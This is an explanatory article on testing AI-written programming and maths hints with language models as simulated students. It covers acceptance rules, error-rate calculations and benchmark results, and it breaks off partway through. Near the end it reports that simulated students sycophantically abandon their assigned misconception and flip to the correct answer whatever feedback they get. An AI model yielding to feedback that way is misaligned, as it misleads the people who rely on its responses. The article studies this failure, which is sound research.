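# Testing AI hints and explanations on simulated users

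## Why test a hint by having a model use it

Language models now write hints for students, explanations of errors and critiques of drafts. Feedback here means any generated text meant to help someone do a task. One way to test feedback is to give it to a second language model, which plays the recipient and attempts the task. This second model is called a simulated user, or a simulated student when the task is a lesson or exercise. The test measures how often the second model completes the task after receiving the feedback, which is called downstream task success. This measure is a quick, inexpensive proxy for whether the feedback helps people, which is what developers and teachers want to know.

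*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why it is useful to test a hint by having a model use it. A user of a programming practice site had to write a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. The program turned the string into a list of letters, reversed the list and compared the result with the original. It wrongly accepted "hq" as a palindrome because the reversal had altered the original list, so the program was comparing that list with itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence hint telling the student to consider "the effect of Python's pass-by-reference behavior on mutable objects like lists".

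The hint is correct, and it leaves the repair (reversing a copy) to the student. But a beginner who makes this mistake may not know what "pass-by-reference" or "mutable" means, in which case the hint won't help. Reading the hint more carefully won't show whether it would help a student. Phung and colleagues had an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5, attempt the repair ten times without help (the baseline run) and ten times with a longer explanation that GPT-4 had written alongside the hint. Two attempts passed the exercise's tests without help, and six passed with the explanation. The simulated student was never given the one-sentence hint itself.

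### Five ways to judge a hint

| Who or what judges | Question it answers | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a rubric | Does the text meet teachers' criteria? | Hours of skilled labour | What this student was stuck on |
| Model acting as judge | Does a model approve the text? | Seconds of computing | Wrong feedback that reads well |
| Student's rating | Did the recipient find it helpful? | A class or paid participants | Whether the recipient could act on it |
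| Student's success | Did the recipient complete the task? | A course or trial, and students exposed to bad hints | What caused the success, and whether anyone learned |
| Simulated user's success | Does a model complete the task with it? | Seconds of computing, and a task that software can mark | Whatever separates the model from the student |

Experts usually judge whether a hint is good. The rubric that Phung and colleagues used asks four yes-or-no questions: whether the hint is correct, whether it is informative, whether it leaves some of the reasoning to the student, and whether it is easy to understand. A hint counts as good only if all four answers are yes. Their two evaluators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) scored feedback from 0 to 2 on five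 criteria. After three rounds of calibration, the three raters' kappas on the total score ranged from 0.55 to 0.58. Expert ratings are therefore noisy, and they also take a lot of time. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling the feedback of five models on 366 faulty high-school programs took 200 person-hours.

Experts also have only the written text to judge from. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared student and expert ratings of 139 hints from a data science course. Experts approved a hint that the student had marked unhelpful in 37 cases, and the reverse happened in 11. One student was wondering how to treat an Excel file with a single sheet, but the hint asked about the file path. The students were not always the better judges, though. In 10 of the 37 cases,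 the student seems simply to have wanted more of the answer than a teacher would give.

A model can apply the same rubric in seconds, but its errors lean one way. Jain and colleagues tested fourteen models as judges of programming feedback. Most passed over 96% of the valid items and caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Suppose a share *g* of the feedback is valid, the judge passes a share *a* of the valid items, and it rejects a share *r* of the invalid ones. The validity rate it reports is then

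*ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*).

If a judge accepts 96% of correct hints (*a* = 0.96) and rejects 25% of wrong ones (*r* = 0.25), it will score a hint writer that is right 92.5% of the time at 94.4%, and one that is right only 60% of the time at 87.6%. The scores differ by about 7 points, while the real gap is more than 32. All fourteen judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may reject more wrong hints. Chen and colleagues found a different bias in OpenAI's o1 model, which scored its own feedback higher than experts did and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

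Model judges do better when they have a reference to check against. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), the judge received an expert's reference answer and scored how much of it each response covered. On 100 responses, its agreement with a human expert had a kappa of 0.655. However, someone has to write the reference answers, and the score describes only the text, so it doesn't show what a reader will do with it.

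Asking readers which hint they prefer may not show which one works, because people can clearly prefer a message before anyone can demonstrate that it helps. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 paid participants a broken Python program with either the standard error message or one of two versions rewritten by a model. Participants found the concise rewrite clearer and less demanding than the standard message. Among the more skilled, 68% fixed the program with the standard message, 82% with the concise rewrite and 90% with a longer, more explanatory one. Among the less skilled, the figures were 46%, 54% and 42%. None of these differences was statistically reliable, though with about 35 people per version, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Santos (2024), participants fixed errors faster with GPT-4's messages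 than with the compiler's in only one of six tasks.

Measuring real students' success is the most direct test, and it need not be expensive. Paying Moraru and colleagues' 103 participants for the reported 26 minutes each, at £9 an hour, comes to roughly £400 before fees and pilot studies. Studying a live course takes longer, and the results are harder to interpret. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) followed a web development course from September 2025 to June 2026, through three models and three feedback formats. Each extra 205 characters of feedback was associated with roughly half the odds that the next submission was correct. Because feedback length wasn't assigned at random, this could mean that long messages confuse people or, equally, that hard errors lead to long messages. The course also offered a separate AI chat assistant, and the researchers had no record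 of who used it.

A simulated user can attempt the same exercise with and without the feedback and carry no memory from one attempt to the next, which no human student can do. No real student sees a bad hint, and a test suite can mark the attempts. However, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring research, lists as the main remaining risk of role-played students that their behaviour mostly reflects the underlying model's habits rather than a well-defined state of a learner's knowledge. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes a tutor that was tested on simulated learners and then on eight real students. The simulation predicted the quality of the tutor's chat answers well, but it missed failures that depended on the students' attention and their patience with the interface.

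### What a simulated user consists of

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. For a simulated student, the prompt holds the exercise, the faulty program, an instruction to repair it and, in the test condition, the feedback. It may also include a line describing a persona, such as a beginner who confuses lists with copies of lists. The prompt in the palindrome test had no such description and just asked for help with fixing a program. Developers can also train a model to act as a student by adjusting its internal parameters on records of real students.

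A language model usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Phung and colleagues generated their hints at 0 and ran their simulated students at 0.5. Ten runs at 0.5 can give ten different repairs, but these differ only by chance, whereas ten human beginners differ in what they know.

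Before language models, engineers tuned dialogue systems on simulated users that ran on hand-written rules or statistics, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recount in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning models contributed the idea of scoring an explanation by what its reader can do afterwards, such as predict the model's next output (simulatability). In programming education, tools built before language models mostly fixed faulty programs, because generating explanations in plain language was too hard. By 2023, PyFiXV, a system that explained syntax errors, was using a model as a simulated student to check each explanation before a real student saw it.

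### Three jobs under one name

Simulated users apply feedback to a task, as in the palindrome test, hold conversations as a student or customer would, and rate what they received, as in a survey. Papers often use one term for all three jobs, but skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

Zhou and colleagues have the clearest demonstration, although their setting is customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent, then compared the conversations and survey answers. Of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, came closest to people's ratings, scoring 78.3 out of 100, but it came last in conversational style, with 22.1. Groups of people compared with one another scored 97.4 on ratings and 87.4 on style.

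Conversation is difficult for simulated students too. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real maths tutoring dialogues. Models given only a prompt did poorly, and models trained on data did much better but still fell well short.

A model might help to guess which style of feedback a class will like, but be nearly useless for guessing how one student in it will rate that feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of biology feedback from 321 Japanese high-school students. Without any information about the students, OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked the group's average scores for different kinds of feedback fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. For individual students' ratings, the correlation was around 0.1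 for many models. Adding six of the student's own ratings as examples raised the best result to 0.48.

A simulated student can be useful for testing feedback even if it writes like a textbook, as long as it fails where students fail and recovers when the hint or explanation would have helped them recover. Scores for style or ratings don't measure that.

### From the model's success to a person's benefit

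Six successful repairs out of ten show how GPT-3.5 performed. Concluding from this that the feedback will benefit students requires four further assumptions.

1. The text caused the success. GPT-3.5 repaired the palindrome program twice with no help, so some of the six successes might have happened anyway.

2. The simulated user responds to the text as people do. Behind the student's error there was probably a misconception, a systematic wrong rule, here that reversing a list leaves the original alone. The model sees the error without holding the rule. It has also met the term "pass-by-reference" in a great deal of training text, and the student may be meeting it for the first time.

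3. People would read the text and follow it. Feedback in a prompt always reaches the model. Students can skim it, distrust it or ignore it, and Mihaylova and colleagues could tell from their logs which submissions had received a hint but not whether anyone had read it.

4. Finishing the task is the benefit wanted. For a programmer at work it may well be. A teacher wants the student to get the next program right alone, and feedback that simply contains the corrected line would do very well on the simulated test and teach little. That is answer leakage.

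If any of these assumptions is false, the inference fails, and the test may underrate a hint as well as overrate it. For example, a real student may succeed with a hint that didn't help a simulated one, because the real student can print the list halfway through, look up an unfamiliar word or ask a neighbour. More model runs can largely test whether the text caused the success. The other three assumptions are about people, so testing them eventually requires data from people.

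## Comparing success with and without the hint

Phung and colleagues introduced the paired comparison used in the palindrome example, in which the same model attempts the same program with and without the text. In their system, when a student asks for help, the software writes a hint, runs the comparison, and shows the student the hint only if the result is good enough.

### From a faulty program to a hint

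GPT-4 was bad at working out what a program does when it runs, so the system first collects a failing test and a repaired program as evidence for it. It runs the student's program on the exercise's tests and records the first failure: the input, the program's output and the correct output. For the palindrome program these were "hq", 1 (meaning yes) and 0. The system then has GPT-4 write ten repaired versions, discards any that fail a test, and keeps the one that changes the fewest tokens of the student's code. The palindrome repair changed one call, so that the program reversed a copy of the list. GPT-4 produced at least one working repair for 92% to 100% of the programs, depending on the dataset. For the rest, the system continued without a repair.

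GPT-4 then receives the exercise, the faulty program, the failing test and the repair. It writes an explanation of the bug and the fix, followed by the one-sentence hint, which is the only part the real student sees. Asking for the explanation first is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which is used because models tend to answer better after setting out their reasoning.

### The acceptance rule

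Let *n*₁ be the number of GPT-3.5's ten unaided attempts that pass every test, and *n*₂ the number that pass out of the ten with the explanation. With *n* = 10, the system delivers the hint if

*n*₂ ≥ *n*₁, and either *n*₂/*n* ≥ 0.50 or *n*₂/*n* ≥ *n*₁/*n* + 0.25.

The first condition is that the explanation must not lower the success rate. If this were the only condition, almost any explanation would pass when GPT-3.5 never succeeds unaided, since zero successes with the explanation would equal zero without it. The rule therefore also requires either success in at least half of the attempts or a gain of 25 percentage points, which means three extra successes in ten attempts. If the hint fails, the system starts again with a new repair, explanation and hint, and 20 new attempts. After three failed trials, the student gets no automatic hint, and a human tutor could step in.

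The palindrome explanation passed easily, with *n*₁ = 2 and *n*₂ = 6. Another program was supposed to merge two strings by alternating their letters. Given "Qh" and "eyNFX", it printed "eQyhNFX" instead of "QehyNFX", because it started with the wrong string whenever the first one was shorter. GPT-4 wrongly attributed the error to how the program cut up the longer string. Over three trials, GPT-3.5 succeeded 8, 6 and 5 times without the explanation and never with it, so the system gave no hint.

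The baseline prompt was the same in all three of those trials, so the spread from 8 to 5 is pure chance and gives some idea of how noisy ten attempts are. The zeros are also ambiguous, because the prompt with the explanation told GPT-3.5 to reply "Explanation is bad." and stop if anything in it was incorrect or too confusing, and such a reply counts as a failed repair. GPT-3.5 may have followed the bad explanation and failed, or it may have declined to try, in which case it was judging the explanation rather than using it as a student would. The instructions also differed, since only the baseline prompt asked for as few changes as possible. A stricter comparison would keep the instructions identical and vary only the explanation.

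### Results against human tutors

Phung and colleagues tested the system on 79 faulty Python programs, 25 from five basic exercises on a practice site and 54 from a data science course. In the course, 24 students had to correct a text-search pattern and 30 had to analyse vaccination records. Two experts rated the hints on the four-question rubric. Precision is the share of delivered hints that were good, and coverage is the share of programs that received a hint.

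| Source of the hints | Basic exercises: precision (coverage) | Text search: precision (coverage) | Data analysis: precision (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the exercise and program only | 66.0% (100%) | 85.4% (100%) | 78.3% (100%) |
| GPT-4 with the failing test added | 72.0% (100%) | 85.4% (100%) | 85.0% (100%) |
| GPT-4 with the failing test and repair | 82.0% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) | 93.3% (100%) |
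| The same, with the simulated-student check | 94.7% (76.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |
| Human tutors | 92.0% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) |

The percentages can be converted to counts, with halves where the two experts disagreed. Without the check, GPT-4 wrote 79 hints, of which 70.5 were good and 8.5 were bad. With the check, the system delivered 62 hints, of which 59.5 were good and 2.5 were bad. The check prevented about six bad hints but also withheld eleven good ones. The tutors had to answer all 79 students, and 72.5 of their hints were good. The system's precision was slightly higher than the tutors', but it would have given 17 students no hint.

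The paper reports that the system differed from every alternative at *p* ≤ 0.0001. However, that test also counted whether a hint was delivered, and every alternative in the table always delivered one. Across the three datasets combined, the check raised precision from 89% to 96%. The standard error of that difference (the typical size of a chance error) is roughly 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

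The two experts were also the two tutors, although neither rated their own hints. No students took part, and Phung and colleagues later found that students and experts often disagree about hints. The experts rated every hint delivered for the basic exercises as easy to understand, including the one about "pass-by-reference behavior".

The simulated student also read the full explanation, whereas a real student would read only the hint. The palindrome explanation includes the instruction to pass a copy of the list, and the hint doesn't. Phung and colleagues defend using the explanation in place of the hint by pointing out that good hints and correct explanations tend to occur together. On the basic exercises, before any check, 82% of the hints were good, 82% of the explanations were correct, and 80% of cases had both. This supports using the explanation to catch cases where GPT-4 has misunderstood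 the bug, but it isn't evidence that a student with only the hint could do what GPT-3.5 did with the full explanation.

### What each part of the check contributes

Phung and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the check at a time. The counts below are again totals over the 79 programs, calculated from their percentages.

| Version of the check | Hints delivered | Good | Bad |
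|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79 | 70.5 | 8.5 |
| Full check | 62 | 59.5 | 2.5 |
| One trial instead of three | 44 | 41.5 | 2.5 |
| Simulated student reads the hint, not the explanation | 57 | 53 | 4 |
| No baseline: only *n*₂/*n* ≥ 0.50 | 65 | 59.5 | 5.5 |
| Only *n*₂ ≥ *n*₁ and *n*₂/*n* ≥ 0.50 | 60 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| Only *n*₂ ≥ *n*₁ | 68 | 64.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 as the simulated student | 75 | 68 | 7 |

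Dropping the baseline more than doubled the number of bad hints and left the number of good ones unchanged. On the text-search exercise, the check then had no effect, because a hint passed for each of the 24 programs. The exact cut-offs matter much less. Requiring only that the explanation does no harm delivered five more good hints than the full rule and one more bad one. This is arguably the better trade-off, though a difference of one bad hint is too small to settle it.

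Using GPT-4, a stronger model, as the student lowered precision to 84.8%, 93.5% and 93.1% on the three datasets. Seven bad hints got through, compared with 8.5 when there was no check. Phung and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to fix the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong, so its success was weak evidence that the explanation was right.

A weaker student model is useful here because the model has to fail often enough without help for good text to make a visible difference, and rely on the text enough for bad text to hurt. GPT-3.5 met both conditions on these programs. The evidence comes from one pair of models, both now several generations old, and concerns how well GPT-3.5 filters GPT-4's mistakes. It doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 resembles a beginner, which would need tests with known misconceptions.

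### How often the rule makes a mistake

The paper doesn't give error rates for the acceptance rule, but anyone can calculate them. The figures in this subsection and the next are such a calculation and not results from the paper. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then given by the binomial formula,

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

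where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For each pair of values of *n*₁ and *n*₂ that satisfies the rule, multiply the two chances together. The sum of these products is the probability that a hint passes one trial. If that probability is *a*, a writer whose hints are all equally good or bad gets one past the check within three trials with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)³.

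| True fix rate without the text | True fix rate with it | Passes one trial | Passes within three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 11% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 87% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% | over 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 96% |

The rule almost never accepts text that badly misleads the simulated student or rejects text that helps a lot, but it often accepts text that makes no difference. When the true success rate is 50% with or without the text, the text passes a single trial about half the time and passes within three trials 87% of the time. This happens because *n*₂ equals or exceeds *n*₁ by luck in 59% of trials, and when it does, it is usually also at least 5.

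The system did well in the experiment, probably because most of GPT-4's bad hints were wrong, not just unhelpful. On the basic exercises, before the check, 84% of the hints were correct and 82% were good overall, so nearly every bad hint contained an error. A newer hint writer makes fewer errors, so a larger share of its bad hints is likely to be correct but unhelpful, and the rule lets most of those through.

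In the last row of the table, the student model is too strong. It fixes 90% of programs with or without the text, so useless text passes within three trials 96% of the time. Misleading text that the model ignores passes just as often, which matches what happened when GPT-4 played the student.

### More attempts, or a required gain

With ten attempts on each side and true rates of 50%, the measured difference in success rates has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The 25-point gain in the rule is barely larger than that. Even the palindrome result could be due to chance. Eight of its 20 attempts succeeded, and randomly dividing the 20 into two groups of ten would put six or more of the successes in the group with the explanation about 8% of the time.

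Running more attempts doesn't help much by itself, because the rule doesn't require a gain once half of the attempts succeed. Always requiring the 25-point gain helps far more. In the table below, the fix rate is 50% without the text, 50% with useless text and 90% with helpful text.

| Rule | Attempts on each side | Useless text passes one trial | Useless text passes within three | Helpful text passes one trial |
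|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 49% | 87% | 99% |
| As published | 100 | 41% | 79% | over 99% |
| 25-point gain always required | 10 | 13% | 35% | 79% |
| 25-point gain always required | 30 | 3% | 8% | 92% |

The stricter rule, which requires a gain, works only on programs that the student model often gets wrong. If GPT-3.5 already succeeds in eight of ten attempts, no explanation can pass, since it would need more than ten successes. A tester who keeps only the programs the model often gets wrong must run the baseline again after choosing them. Some will have been chosen because the model was unlucky the first time, and their success rate will rise on the next run whatever the explanation contains.

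Comparing two hint writers is easier than judging each hint. Averaging over 79 programs, with ten attempts on each side, reduces the standard error from the model's randomness to about 2.5 points. Differences between programs add uncertainty that more attempts on the same programs don't reduce, so extra computing is usually better used on more programs.

Phung and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.25 themselves, whereas the predecessor system, PyFiXV, set its cut-off using examples that experts had already rated. *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (Phung, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) describes how PyFiXV used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, as the simulated student. Codex received the faulty program with the explanation as its instruction and made ten attempts. PyFiXV accepted the explanation if the number of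 attempts that exactly matched the repaired program, ignoring spacing and comments, reached a threshold. The researchers tested thresholds on 60 rated examples and, of the thresholds that reached 70% precision, picked the one with the highest coverage.

On 240 programs from a teaching environment called TigerJython, the check raised precision from 38.9% to 76.0% and cut coverage from 92.5% to 31.2%. On 240 programs from the competition site Codeforces, precision rose from 55.2% to 72.4% and coverage fell from 98.8% to 64.2%. A perfect filter with the same precision would have reached 47.1% and 75.0% coverage, respectively. A simpler filter that rejected long explanations reached only 48.6% and 61.6% precision. PyFiXV had no baseline run, so a repair that Codex would have made without the explanation still counted as a success for the explanation. But its threshold had a known relation to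 expert ratings, which the later system's fixed cut-offs lack.

### What later systems kept and changed

Three classroom systems from 2025 use the first half of the 2023 design. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) describes one that runs the student's program, has GPT-4 repair it, discards the repair if it fails the tests, and then asks for a hint. The systems in *Closing the Loop* (2025) and *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) do much the same with the later GPT-4o. All three give the hint to the student without first trying it on a simulated student. That check may have been left out because it is slow and withholds some hints. Three full trials take 60 attempts by the student model, and about a fifth of the students in the original experiment would have received no hint. As a different safeguard, the system in *Closing the Loop* lets students pass their question on to an instructor.

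*ValiAssist* (2026) has instructors direct the check from the start. They review some of the generated feedback, and the system turns their judgements into rules for when feedback needs a particular edit. In about 70% of the reviewing episodes, the judgement depended on both the student's code and the feedback message. A filter that reads only the message would miss those problems, whereas a simulated student would at least be given the code.

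*Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents* (Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simulated students to check whether newly generated exercises are understandable. Twenty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, attempt each exercise from its description, and the exercise passes if at least half succeed. Experts judged 99% of the exercises that passed this check comprehensible, compared with 87% of unchecked ones. The full system, in which GPT-4o also played a tutor who checked the tests and the topic, reached 87.3% precision and 84.0% coverage with up to ten tries for each exercise. The check has no paired baseline and doesn't need one, because the description is the task itself rather than an aid to it.

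Leaving out the no-feedback baseline can change the conclusion about whether feedback helps. *DebugTA* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a student who revises a program over up to three rounds of suggestions. On entry-level exercises, a student taught by another copy of the same model ended with a fully correct program in 68.5% of cases, compared with 78.7% when GPT-4o-mini worked alone. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. The tutor could see a correct solution, and the researchers gave zero to any final program that resembled it too closely, which happened in 19.4% of cases. If all of those had counted as fixes, the taught student would have reached about 88%. DebugTA itself, which adds tools for finding a similar correct solution and matching its variable names to the student's, reached 94.4%.

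A before-and-after comparison is not a substitute for a paired one. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, gave simulated students 250 school maths problems in each of eleven languages. A student who got a problem wrong received a hint and tried again. The researchers then calculated the student gain,

*G* = 100 × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before.

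Because students retried only the problems they got wrong, the gain can't be negative. A hint that confuses the student scores the same as one that does nothing, and a second attempt that succeeds by luck counts as a success for the hint. Dividing by the earlier accuracy also makes the gain larger when that accuracy was low. A rise from 5% to 10% gives a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 55% gives 10%. This may partly explain why, in one set-up, English hints produced a gain of 46.0% in languages with little training data and 8.7% in languages with plenty.

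*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) includes the missing comparison, a second attempt without a hint. It tests how well models repair code over several turns, and in some runs they get the extra turns but no hints. The benchmark also makes its hints more explicit only when a model needs it, and records how explicit they had to be. This is more informative than recording only whether the hint worked, because a hint writer may do well only when it is allowed to spell out the fix.

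### Finding a student model that still needs help

Researchers have mostly followed the advice to use a weaker student. Nguyen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both used GPT-4o-mini as the student. In maths, Tonga and colleagues used Mistral-7B and Aya-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Automatic Generation of Question Hints for Mathematics Problems using Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It also put the student's first answer back into the prompt to make sure that the student who received the hint was the one who had made the mistake.

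But weak models are now good at fixing short programs. *How Small is Enough?* (2025) tested small models on QuixBugs, a standard set of 40 short faulty programs. Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, each fixed 38 of the 40 Python versions without any hint. Codex, which simulated the student in PyFiXV, fixed 39. QuixBugs has been public for years, so the answers may have been in the models' training data, and its programs are textbook algorithms, not beginners' work. Still, GPT-4o-mini had a 78.7% success rate without hints on real students' entry-level errors in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

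A student model that fixes 95% of programs unaided can improve by at most 5 points with a hint, and the published rule would approve nearly every hint. Harder exercises leave more room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini alone fixed only 12.0% and 18.4% of the programs in Fu and colleagues' two harder datasets. But those are algorithm and competition problems, so the results are weak evidence about hints for someone in the first weeks of a course. Before relying on any student model, a tester should measure its unaided success rate on the actual exercises and report it beside the result.

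Another option is to train a model to make students' mistakes. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the successive submissions of real programming students. With only a prompt and no training, the models produced valid code at 53% and 57% of the steps, while the best training method raised this to over 95%. The prompted models' grades also followed the real students' grades less closely than the trained models' did.

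Even a trained simulator can overestimate how much students will use feedback. *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (2026) examined cases in which a simulator of programming students failed to predict what the real student did next. In 48% of them, the real student resubmitted the same code despite the feedback. In another 44%, the student used the feedback less than the simulator predicted, and in only 8% the student used it more.

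## Checking that the simulated student responds to what the feedback says

A weak model given a confused student's faulty program doesn't have the misconception behind it. Even if the model is told that the program is right, it can still use everything it learned about programming in training, and at any sign of a mistake it may solve the exercise again from scratch. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. If the new solution works, the hint gets credit for a repair that "that's wrong, try again" would also have produced.

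In Phung and colleagues' test, the baseline prompt and the prompt with feedback both asked GPT-3.5 to fix a faulty program, so being told that something was wrong can't explain a difference between the two runs. But a detailed hint about some other mistake might have worked just as well. To find out, a tester needs plausible hints that are wrong for the student in question.

### Three kinds of feedback on one error

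Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, built such a test for school maths. They start from a problem, a wrong answer and the misconception behind it, and give the simulated student one of three kinds of feedback:

- Targeted feedback addresses the misconception that led to the answer.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception that would be plausible on a similar problem.
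- Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote both the targeted and the misaligned feedback. The prompts for both asked for one to three encouraging sentences that didn't reveal the answer, and differed only in the description of the misconception. The two kinds of feedback are therefore similar in style and differ mainly in relevance.

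One problem is to solve |*x* + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The student answers 13, and the targeted feedback points out that an absolute value is never negative. The misaligned feedback warns against separating the +1 from the *x* inside the bars, which is sound advice about a mistake this student didn't make. Given the misaligned version, Qwen3-80B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, replied that the equation has no solution and that it had forgotten absolute values can't be negative. The feedback hadn't mentioned either point, so the model must have found the error itself.

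Do and colleagues took about 1,000 problems from each of two datasets, Malrule and Eedi. Malrule pairs arithmetic problems with the wrong answers that known faulty rules produce. Eedi contains real multiple-choice maths questions in which experts have linked wrong options to misconceptions. The misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception, which comes from the same area of maths in Malrule and from another wrong option in the same question in Eedi.

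A flip is a change from the wrong answer to the correct one. If *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the shares of flips under targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = *F*_T − (*F*_M + *F*_G)/2.

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the simulated student always flips under targeted feedback and never under either control, and 0 if targeted feedback works only as well as the average of the two controls.

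### Near-zero scores for seven models

Do and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. In the basic prompt, they told each model that it was a student learning maths who believed its answer was correct. The flip rates below are for targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, in that order.

| Model | Malrule flip rates | Eedi flip rates | SFS on Malrule | SFS on Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
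| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 68%, 59% | 66%, 59%, 51% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91%, 89%, 73% | 90%, 86%, 78% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94%, 93%, 92% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 95%, 94%, 93% | 98%, 96%, 97% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96%, 95%, 95% | 98%, 97%, 98% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95%, 94%, 92% | 96%, 94%, 95% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96%, 94%, 93% | 97%, 95%, 97% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

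For Llama 3.3 70B on Malrule, the average of the two controls is (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.81, so the score is 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10. For Qwen3-4B, the average is 0.925, so the score is 0.94 − 0.925 = 0.015. The table lists this score as 0.01 because the published flip rates are rounded.

Llama's higher score is less impressive than it looks. The formula can be rearranged as

SFS = (*F*_T − *F*_M) + (*F*_M − *F*_G)/2.

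The first part measures how much better relevant feedback works than irrelevant feedback, and the second measures how much better detailed feedback works than a bare "that's wrong". For Llama 3.3 70B on Malrule, the two parts are 0.02 and 0.08. Four fifths of the score therefore comes from responding to detail of any kind, and on relevance alone Llama is only one point ahead of Qwen3-4B.

This makes such models nearly useless for comparing hints. Suppose a tester gives Qwen3-4B one hint that addresses the student's misconception and another that addresses a different one. At the Malrule rates, the model would succeed 94% of the time with the first hint and 93% with the second. By the standard sample-size formula, a test would need about 9,500 attempts with each hint to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

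Changes to the prompt didn't help much. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback related to their approach to the problem raised the best score only to 0.14. Do and colleagues also had the models explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the misconception, then abandoned the misconception as soon as they received the feedback.

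Reading the transcripts would probably not reveal the problem. Do and colleagues sorted the replies into six types, including flips where the model engaged with the feedback and flips where it just gave in. The stronger models just gave in on few of their flips. Most of their flips came with a sensible explanation that referred to the feedback, even when the feedback was irrelevant, so a teacher might think the student had understood.

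The score also depends on how easy the problems are. The models that flipped most often under generic feedback had the lowest scores, because they could solve the problems without guidance. With control rates of 0.93 and 0.92, Qwen3-4B could have scored at most 0.075 even if it had flipped every time under targeted feedback. Harder problems would allow higher scores, but a higher score might only show that the model needed the mathematics in the targeted feedback to reach the answer, not that it holds a misconception. This dependence is still useful for catching wrong hints, as when GPT-3.5 was a better filter than GPT-4.

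### What happens when the prompt states the misconception

One objection to this test is that the models were never told which misconception they were supposed to have. They were given the problem, the wrong answer and the feedback, and had to work out the faulty rule, which may be why they didn't stick to it.

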